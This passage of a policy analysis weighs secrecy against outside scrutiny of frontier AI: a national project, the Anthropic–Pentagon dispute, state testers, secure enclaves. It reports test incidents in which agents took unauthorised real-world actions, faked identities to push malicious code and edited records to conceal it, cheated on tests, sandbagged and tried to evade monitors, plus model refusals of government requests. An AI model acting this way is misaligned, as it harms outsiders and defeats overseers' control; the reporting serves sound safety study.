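Security clearances would shrink the pool of safety researchers. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad, and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals. Many outside safety researchers would also be ineligible or hard to clear. Apollo Research, for example, has its main office in London.

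The reason for the exclusion is that Chinese officials, according to Harris and Harris's sources, put pressure on researchers through relatives in China, starting with their healthcare or careers and sometimes going as far as imprisonment. The pressure can reach American citizens too. Harris and Harris suggest faster vetting and a large expansion of Limited Access Authorizations, which let foreigners do some classified work. These authorizations generally go no higher than Secret, while the strictest protection for model weights resembles that for Top Secret material, so the government would probably also have to change the rules.

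Hammond's sites for academics would solve part of the problem, because many of the sites would need no secrecy. But his example of medium-risk work in 2023 was a model slightly more powerful than GPT-4, which the labs surpassed long ago. Unless officials raised the thresholds, today's frontier training would fall in the high-risk tier, and academics without clearances would study older or weaker models. They could still develop useful methods, but someone inside the project would have to test whether those methods worked on the newest model.

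### A mission to win

A project's purpose affects how its leaders treat bad news. Many lab insiders told Harris and Harris that their labs' leaders would not act on signs of deception in a model, especially under pressure to release new capabilities. Harris and Harris expect rivalry with China to put similar pressure on a national project, perhaps before anyone has solved the problem of deceptive models. They remain optimistic that researchers can solve it well enough. The alignment researchers they spoke to typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI between 10% and 80%.

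The Manhattan Project shows that a project can continue after its original reason is gone. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its effort. Almost all the others stayed, and the work sped up. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the analysts who track foreign AI projects to work separately from the people building the American one, so that the builders cannot justify haste by exaggerating a rival's progress.

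The same paper acknowledges that its rules conflict with racing. Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed the rules strictly would have to pause, possibly for a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should accept the pause. A director whom Congress had appointed to beat China to AGI would find that very hard and could lose the job for trying.

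### One lab, one set of mistakes

Merging the labs would end a race between them, but it would also remove the rivals best equipped to notice each other's errors. Anthropic and OpenAI could test each other's models in 2025 because they had trained them separately. A single project would probably build each model with methods, data and staff from the previous one, so its models and their monitors would be more likely to share a weakness.

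The government could keep two teams, as it keeps two laboratories to design warheads. This would bring back some rivalry, but a common director could order both to stop, which nobody can do with two private companies today. The teams would need different training methods as well as different managers. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to give each approach to safety its own team would diversify the ideas, but those teams might all be studying the same models.

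### What rivals might do

Hours of negotiation among American labs would matter little if the project provoked an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would not wait while the United States tried to gain permanent dominance. They expect states to sabotage such attempts, beginning with spying and covert cyberattacks and perhaps escalating to strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Other states could easily find a large, remote and heavily guarded site, and the government would struggle to deny its purpose.

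The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had called the Commission's plan a "suicide race" months earlier. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) argues that AGI would start an intelligence explosion that nobody knows how to control, and that a race would leave no time to learn how, so even the winner would lose control. He presents this outcome as almost inevitable, whereas Harris and Harris heard a wide range of estimates. But even a 10% chance of losing control would be a strong reason not to make speed the project's main aim.

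Supporters reply that the race has already begun. Harris and Harris cite Chinese investment in AI infrastructure of around a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power. They also think China might steal the work of a private lab close to superintelligence and then sabotage the lab. On that view, keeping development private would not prevent an attack and would leave the target less protected. This is a fair point about theft, but it is less persuasive about provocation, because Harris and Harris want the project to help disrupt similar projects abroad, which would give other governments another reason to strike first.

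### Two more open models

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a national programme modelled on the Apollo Moon programme. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They note that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of American output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, but that Apollo was public and civilian. Their programme would fund safety research, education, energy and alternatives to the techniques that AI companies favour. They regard AGI as a general-purpose technology and doubt that its mere existence would give one country a decisive advantage. They also warn that a contest of giant construction projects would suit China.

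Apollo's openness helped people outside NASA investigate a serious safety failure. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, the Senate held public hearings. Senator Walter Mondale used them to press NASA about a 1965 internal review that harshly criticised the company building the spacecraft, which NASA had not shared with Congress. A classified project could have kept such a review secret. But a Moon rocket was much less useful to a thief than a frontier model would be, and Chessen and Martell do not explain in detail how an open programme would protect its weights, though they expect attempts to lock up AGI knowledge to fail.

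The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed another alternative, "open global investment", in 2025. Private companies would develop AGI under government regulation and stronger corporate governance, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. Foreign investors would profit from an American success and have less reason to sabotage it. Shareholders can demand information and vote on directors, so this arrangement would give some outsiders influence that a classified project would not. It would do much less to find a scheming model, because investors mostly examine a company's finances and many would gain from a faster release.

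### How the Pentagon treated a lab's safety conditions

A government-run project would protect safety research only if officials respected inconvenient findings. The closest real-world test is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company held a Top Secret facility clearance. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused,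 he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

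Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it and had denied it a fair process. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, produced after two of the three disputed actions. The government had abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access its models after the military installed them, and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act made little sense if officials really feared sabotage. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

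On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked requests from government users. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's opinions, and that elected and appointed leaders must decide how to balance such risks.

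Only Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

The two courts applied different laws and emphasised different facts. The California court found that Anthropic's two limits on military use were only contractual, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used the models or enforce the limits technically. It also examined a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security work. On this evidence, the two limits seem less likely to cause a sudden refusal during a battle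 than the appeals majority feared, though training can also make a model refuse in ways its developer did not plan.

The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument that does not depend on sabotage. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, says that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. It adds that if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential tool, commanders cannot be sure the tool will be available. Many people who worry about AI would also prefer that elected governments, not chief executives, decide how to fight wars.

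The dispute concerned how the military would use a model, so it doesn't show that officials would suppress evidence of misalignment. But Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it had made a technical judgement that its model was not reliable enough. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but still threatened to punish it for acting on them. Inside a state project, researchers who reached the same judgement would have no contract to enforce and no company that could refuse the work. The Board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would also have limited power here, since others would make the decisions about strategic use.

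### Moves towards state control in 2026

Hegseth's threat was a step towards a government-run project. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that the Defense Production Act might let a president create one without nationalising any company, by obliging labs to accept defence contracts and directing the supply of computing power, though the extent of these powers is disputed. Hegseth did not carry out the threat. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reported that on 3 September, a week after the California ruling, the Pentagon said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk.

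By late August, officials in other parts of the government were discussing how to use the company's Mythos model in sensitive work. The June export order and the classified framework for new models gave officials more control over who could use privately built systems, while the companies continued to train them.

The government has its own large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission uses the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data to build AI for research in fields such as energy and materials. It does not merge the frontier labs or take over their safety work.

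## Government evaluators as a substitute for open scrutiny

Government testing is a milder form of state involvement than a government-run project. The labs stay private and keep their secrets, and public employees examine new models on the public's behalf. If those employees could find what outside researchers would find, lockdown would reduce safety much less. The two best-known testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science and technology department.

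### How a state tester gets a model

Neither body has a legal right to access a frontier model. Labs voluntarily agree to provide access before release, and they may switch off customer-facing filters so that testers can see what a model can do without them. In its first year, AISI focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access, and that autumn their staff examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together.

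State testers have access to secret knowledge about threats, an advantage private evaluators cannot match. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing how to build one, and American law classifies most of that knowledge. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US weapons programme, tested Claude models and helped Anthropic build a filter that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early trials. Governments also have buildings and networks approved for secret material, where testers can check a model's answers against classified documents.

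Marta Granados Hernández makes the case for the British institute in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations. The institute hired well from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, and it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. Few people would want the testers to publish those weaknesses before OpenAI had fixed them.

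AISI publishes a good deal, including Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. Some of its results bear directly on the AI race. In mid-2026 it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

CAISI publishes less, and its best-known evaluations are of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute jointly judged that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models. Since June, the US government has also run a classified process for testing models, and outsiders cannot see the results.

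### How much of the work concerns misalignment

When ministers founded the UK AI Safety Institute in 2023, its scope included both safety and security, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and emphasized weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but it kept its research on losing control of AI.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its instructions mention covert, malicious behaviour only in the models of foreign adversaries. They don't prevent CAISI from looking for scheming in American models, but they don't require it.

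AISI had listed about 40 blog posts for 2026 by late October. Judging by titles and summaries, about nine concern models that misbehave, or ways to monitor them or prevent misbehavior. About thirteen concern hacking, biology or criminal misuse, and the rest are mostly about tools, partnerships and evaluation methods. Posts are a crude measure of effort, but misalignment is a substantial part of the institute's work, though not the largest.

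That part has produced useful results. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Its staff have also tried to defeat the monitors that labs use on their own AI agents. The institute also supports outside researchers through a fund, worth £27 million with its partners' contributions, that had awarded grants to 60 alignment projects by February.

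However, its access is better suited to finding dangerous abilities than hidden aims. In its sabotage tests, for example, it could not read GPT-5's reasoning.

### June: Washington goes first

The White House published its executive order on early government previews, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. RUSI points out that Anthropic announced the same day that it was widening access to its Mythos model.

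Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company the export-control letter that led it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July. The official grounds were concerns about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and the immediate cause was a disagreement over the severity of a method for bypassing the model's safeguards.

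The dispute was about the kind of technical question a state tester exists to answer. But after a meeting at the G7 summit that month, the White House and Anthropic were reportedly working on a framework for assessing how severe such flaws are. That suggests they had no agreed way to do this when Lutnick sent the letter.

Officials kept their new role after the directive ended. In July the administration was still dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). In August it completed the testing framework, which it has since refused to publish.

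### July: an evaluator's tests reach real people

By late July the British institute was testing Mythos 5, one of the two models Anthropic had withdrawn. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes what went wrong. Across 122 runs, seven models searched simulated networks for protected data. The testers had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' hacking filters to find out what a capable attacker could achieve.

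Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

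In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented identities and used them to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases it was narrowly avoided because individual people were vigilant.

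| What contributed | What the institute changed or planned |
|---|---|
| Models had open internet access as a matter of routine | Staff must justify internet access each time, and finer controls limit what a model can reach |
| Nobody was watching the runs live; general security monitoring caught the traffic | Monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens |
| Faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible without going out of bounds | Extra checks that each task has an intended solution |
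| Testers had not told the models what they must not do online | Tests that assume a model may exceed its remit and limit the possible damage in advance |

Faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The institute could not be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. It said it would ask METR to review the incident independently, and on 1 October it published an update on its security changes and remaining work.

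Evaluators, including private ones, therefore add risk of their own. OpenAI disclosed another incident, on 29 July, during a hacking evaluation involving the security company Irregular. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI promised to review outside testers' requests for internet access.

The institute also responded well. It told GitHub, contacted the other people and organisations affected, and published an account and a 35-page technical report a week after finding the problem. A classified tester could have kept the episode secret, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the Green Run at Hanford.

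### September: British testers have to wait

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to the British institute. On 22 September it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

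In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security reason makes some sense for a model that is very good at finding software weaknesses, since a country would want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. It would be more persuasive if the institute were a likely source of leaks, but the official did not say so or mention the July incident. The policy must also be recent, because in April the institute evaluated Mythos Preview within a week of its announcement. CEPA describes the institute as the only non-American body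 allowed to judge that model's safety.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, publicly acknowledged that it did not have access to Mythos 5.1, but the British government mostly worked in private. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, allowing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share unreleased models again (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the administration and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for confirmation.

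The restriction lasted only a few weeks, but it affected the strongest models at the time, probably because governments have more reason to keep more capable models from others. British testers are therefore most likely to lose access to the models that most need testing.

### Whether a few good testers can replace many others

Supporters of state testing can argue that a competent tester with deep access is more useful than many outsiders who can only ask questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state team has a 50% chance of finding a hidden fault and each outsider has a 1% chance. If the outsiders' chances are independent, it takes 69 of them to match the state team.

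The British institute's own research supports this. In an experiment AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another tried to identify them using ten methods. Questioning failed because the models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Further training on a single correct example reliably brought out their full ability. It sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, which produced false alarms. This training was the most useful technique, but it needed at least AL2 access, which outsiders rarely get.

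So this is a good argument for giving state testers deep access, but a much weaker one for excluding everyone else. In the invented example, the state team and the 69 outsiders together would find the fault 75% of the time. Outsiders are also the only ones who can check the state team's work.

The independence of CAISI, the American tester, is in doubt. By November it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story. The White House also helps decide who may use new models and wants American labs to win the race, so it has reasons to prefer some findings to others. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would have trouble telling if someone did, because the government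 keeps the framework and its classified test results secret.

Britain's institute is less exposed to American politics but has its own conflict of interest. Its parent department promotes the AI industry and has signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on using AI in public services. This conflict is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's was, because the department does not build frontier models.

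Labs are freer to refuse some governments than others. RUSI argues that a company the Pentagon has labelled a supply-chain risk has little power to refuse an American request for access, and that giving the government early access can win a lab contracts. Britain has much less to offer or threaten. The European Union's AI Office has published legal powers to demand documents and evaluate models, but labs are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. Even when a law secures access, a lab may lack the goodwill to volunteer information that the tester did not know to ask for.

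Nobody has to act on what either institute finds. CEPA's article acknowledges that the British institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. Labs have been willing to fix weaknesses in their safeguards, which usually takes days or weeks and spares them embarrassment. Responding to evidence that a model might be scheming would require a long delay or retraining, and no lab has yet faced such a finding from a state tester. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also cannot give orders, but it can require the Energy Secretary to respond publicly to its recommendations. Legislators could give AI testers the same power over labs without letting them block a release.

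On 9 October the US administration's AI task force told developers to report security incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this to a test in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The incident reports go to the government, which decides what the public learns.

The administration does not seem to consider its own testing sufficient either. Its nonbinding accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX provides for outside safety auditors, and on 3 December the companies agreed to hire them by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

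## Secure enclaves and controlled remote access

The auditors that the companies have agreed to hire will need a way to examine models without taking copies. In February 2023 Meta sent approved researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights, and the whole model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, RUSI, 2026). The alternative is structured access, in which the lab controls how outsiders interact with a model so that they can study it but not copy it.

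### Three ways to study a model without holding it

The simplest form of controlled access is a supervised interface, where the lab keeps the model on its own servers and approved researchers send it requests over the internet. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed a "research API" that would let researchers fine-tune the model, see the probability of each possible next word, and keep using one version after the lab had released a newer one. The lab can watch the sessions and cut off anyone who misbehaves. But it can also see every test question, and researchers have to trust it to tell them which version is answering. The lab also decides what the interface allows. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a company could cite cost to refuse any audit that its interface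 did not support.

In a guarded reading room, the researcher works at a computer with no outside connection, and staff check any notes before the researcher takes them out. Lawyers in patent cases inspect secret source code this way. The researcher can follow up an unexpected result immediately, but the room holds few people and the host chooses who enters.

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. It can protect the tester's secrets as well as the lab's. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to hide. A lab that has seen the test questions may train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. For this reason, the organisers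 of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully secret set. A model that had seen a test for scheming during training might also recognise it later.

### How a sealed test works

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip. When an enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. In a process called attestation, the chip signs the fingerprint with a key derived from its secret numbers, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.

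A signed fingerprint is useful only if people know which software it belongs to. Ideally, the developers publish the source code so anyone can rebuild the program and get the same fingerprint. Each side also sends the chip a random number to include in its signed report, which proves that the report is new.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe the rest of the procedure in *Double Blind Evals*:

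1. The lab or the tester rents a suitable machine and starts the agreed software. Whoever does this can switch the machine off but gains no other special power.
2. Each side asks the chip for a signed report and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange a dummy model and dummy questions to practise on.
4. The lab uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester uploads the questions and scoring code, all over encrypted connections.
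5. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the recipients the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

Step 5 is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. The software then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic, that cannot send data out of the enclave. The tester doesn't learn how the lab's model works, but knows that the hidden code cannot copy the questions.

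### What the pilots showed

The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that manages these steps. OpenMined first tested an enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and the British AI institute, using public material in place of secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

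Two pilots with real secrets followed. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced them on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with questions that no model had processed before. The questions came from the benchmark consortium MLCommons and covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, and the testers could not see the weights.

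The testers had to trust Google more than the procedure intends, however. Gemini runs on Google's own code, and rewriting it with public functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Google also owned the machine, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint. The technical report discloses these gaps, although most of the people who wrote it work for Google or OpenMined.

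Flash Lite was a small model, well behind Google's best, and the technical report describes the method but not the model's scores. The testers had roughly AL1 access. The pilots showed that a major lab's lawyers and security staff would allow real weights into an enclave with someone else's secret questions, but not that an enclave helps anyone find a hidden fault.

That would require a way to examine the model's internal activity from outside the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a design in which testers request analyses through a standard interface and a filter limits the output. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production use, but the interface still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds a gap across the field between the secure auditing systems that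 are possible and those in use.

### Which access is cheap and which is costly

Hurel and colleagues published their study in May 2026 after three workshops and consultations, with 39 experts taking part in all. Their Access–Risk Matrix sets types of access against seven risks:

- **Theft:** someone gets a working copy of the model, including by distillation.
- **Reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the lab's methods to build a similar model.
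- **Manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak:** someone gets round the safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone leaks sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's passwords or keys.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

An eighth column rates the harm that people might then do with the model. A high rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, medium that it helps substantially, and low that it contributes only a little. These are five of the matrix's eight rows:

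| Access to | Theft | Recon-struction | Manip-ulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
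| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |

Querying a model gets a medium rating for theft risk because its answers can be used to train a copy, which is called distillation. Evaluators send far fewer queries than the lab's customers do, so a limit on queries would remove most of this risk. The high rating for jailbreaks is less of a concern if the model is already on sale, since any customer can try the same jailbreaks. Evaluator access does add risk when the model is unreleased or has its filters off.

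Reading a model's internals is rated a high theft risk because someone who can read the weights can copy them. An enclave addresses this risk by letting the evaluator run calculations on the weights without seeing them. Changing the internals is rated a high manipulation risk, but an altered copy can harm customers only if it reaches them. Much of that risk disappears if the evaluator fine-tunes an isolated copy and the lab then deletes it.

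Hurel and colleagues rate querying a model and seeing its evaluation results as the least risky forms of access overall, and changing its internals as the most risky. Sharing capability levels and safety evidence therefore carries fairly little security risk, although leaked test results could show attackers a model's known weaknesses. Letting outsiders look inside the model is risky unless the lab contains that access well, and details of training may be the riskiest information to share.

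The recommended safeguards are mostly ordinary security practice. The study suggests guarding against theft with enclaves, systems that block exports, session logs and staff screening. Hardware security keys would protect credentials, and access would expire automatically. Automatic expiry might have shortened the episode in April, when contractors' route to Anthropic's models stayed open for several weeks. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. The lab is responsible for every technical safeguard, so an evaluator's access still depends on the lab's willingness to build them.

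Google, which funded the study, trains models that outsiders want to examine and sells enclave computing, so it could gain from a long list of risks or from a recommendation to use enclaves. RUSI urges companies not to let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation, so its advice does not read like an excuse for secrecy. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They cover only what people might do with access, not the possibility that a model might misuse it, as happened in the British institute's tests two months later.

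### Which limits engineers could remove

Enclaves suit fixed tests better than exploratory research. In the 2024 pilot, agreeing on one test took about 27 minutes, so a researcher who wanted to try 20 ideas in a day would need about nine hours of approvals. The two sides could approve a list of operations in advance, but the list wouldn't cover methods nobody has thought of yet.

Research on training data has the same difficulty. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes a demonstration, run with OpenMined, in which outsiders could query a private dataset without access to it. Bucknall and colleagues note that queries can show whether a particular item is in a dataset, but are probably not enough to find harmful material that nobody has thought to ask about. Better engineering would reduce this problem, but a reading room or a flexible interface will probably remain better for exploration.

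Results can also leak information about the model. A thousand pass-or-fail answers amount to 125 bytes, which reveals almost nothing about a two-terabyte model. Recordings of internal activity can reveal much more. If a hypothetical model of that size had 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every word, recording all of them for a million words would produce two terabytes, as much data as the model itself. The recording could help a rival train an imitation, though it would not be a copy of the weights. A filter can limit the leakage but not eliminate it, because a result that revealed nothing about the model would be useless to the tester.

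Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from earlier secure enclaves, for instance by measuring side effects of the chip's work. In October 2025, academics published TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000 to recover the keys Intel chips use to sign attestation reports. Someone with those keys could fake a report.

Manufacturers can fix each flaw, but they can't prove they have found them all, and the lowest layer of a chip's software is closed to outside inspection. Mathematical proofs could show which model produced an answer without relying on a chip, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* estimates that they would slow the model by several orders of magnitude. If a lab protects its weights by keeping the enclave in its own data centre, a hardware flaw would mainly put the tester's questions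 at risk.

Model size is probably the easiest limit to overcome. The 2026 pilot with AVERI used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 such chips just to hold the weights. The chips would need encrypted links, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters next.

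Evaluators using an enclave also see only the model that the lab puts into it. A lab could submit a well-behaved version and use another. Fingerprinting the weights could largely solve this. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed test results, so that users could check that the model answering them is the one that passed. For this to work, the lab would also have to run its everyday models in enclaves, including those it uses internally. Even then, a model might recognise that it is being tested.

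A secure enclave cannot show how a lab behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to information that testing a model cannot supply, such as source code, training data and internal evaluation results, and finds that outsiders currently get very little of it. Labs could put some of those files in an enclave, but they would still choose which ones. Even a perfect test of OpenAI's models in an enclave would not have revealed that staff had switched off the safeguards before the Hugging Face break-in.

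## Evaluators embedded inside the labs

An embedded assessment puts independent evaluators inside the lab, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents, so they can examine the behavior of both the lab and its models. This offers something to both sides of the lockdown dispute, because the evaluators see more than a remote tester does and the weights and records stay in the building.

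The most detailed plan is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank GovAI. It describes the benefits and drawbacks and works through seven questions that a lab and its evaluators have to settle first. Jacob Charnock also led the paper behind the AL1 to AL3 scale.

### What evaluators gain by being there

A remote tester can question a model, but cannot see what jobs the lab gives it, which systems it can reach or who reads the alarms. The lab could build a replica of its systems for outsiders, but they would have trouble confirming that it was accurate, and it would soon be out of date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside groups have often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release, whereas the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier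 in development.

People on site can also ask an engineer what a puzzling record means, sit in on meetings, and compare the lab's documents with what they see staff doing. If something goes wrong while they are there, an investigation can start sooner because they already know the systems and have signed the legal agreements.

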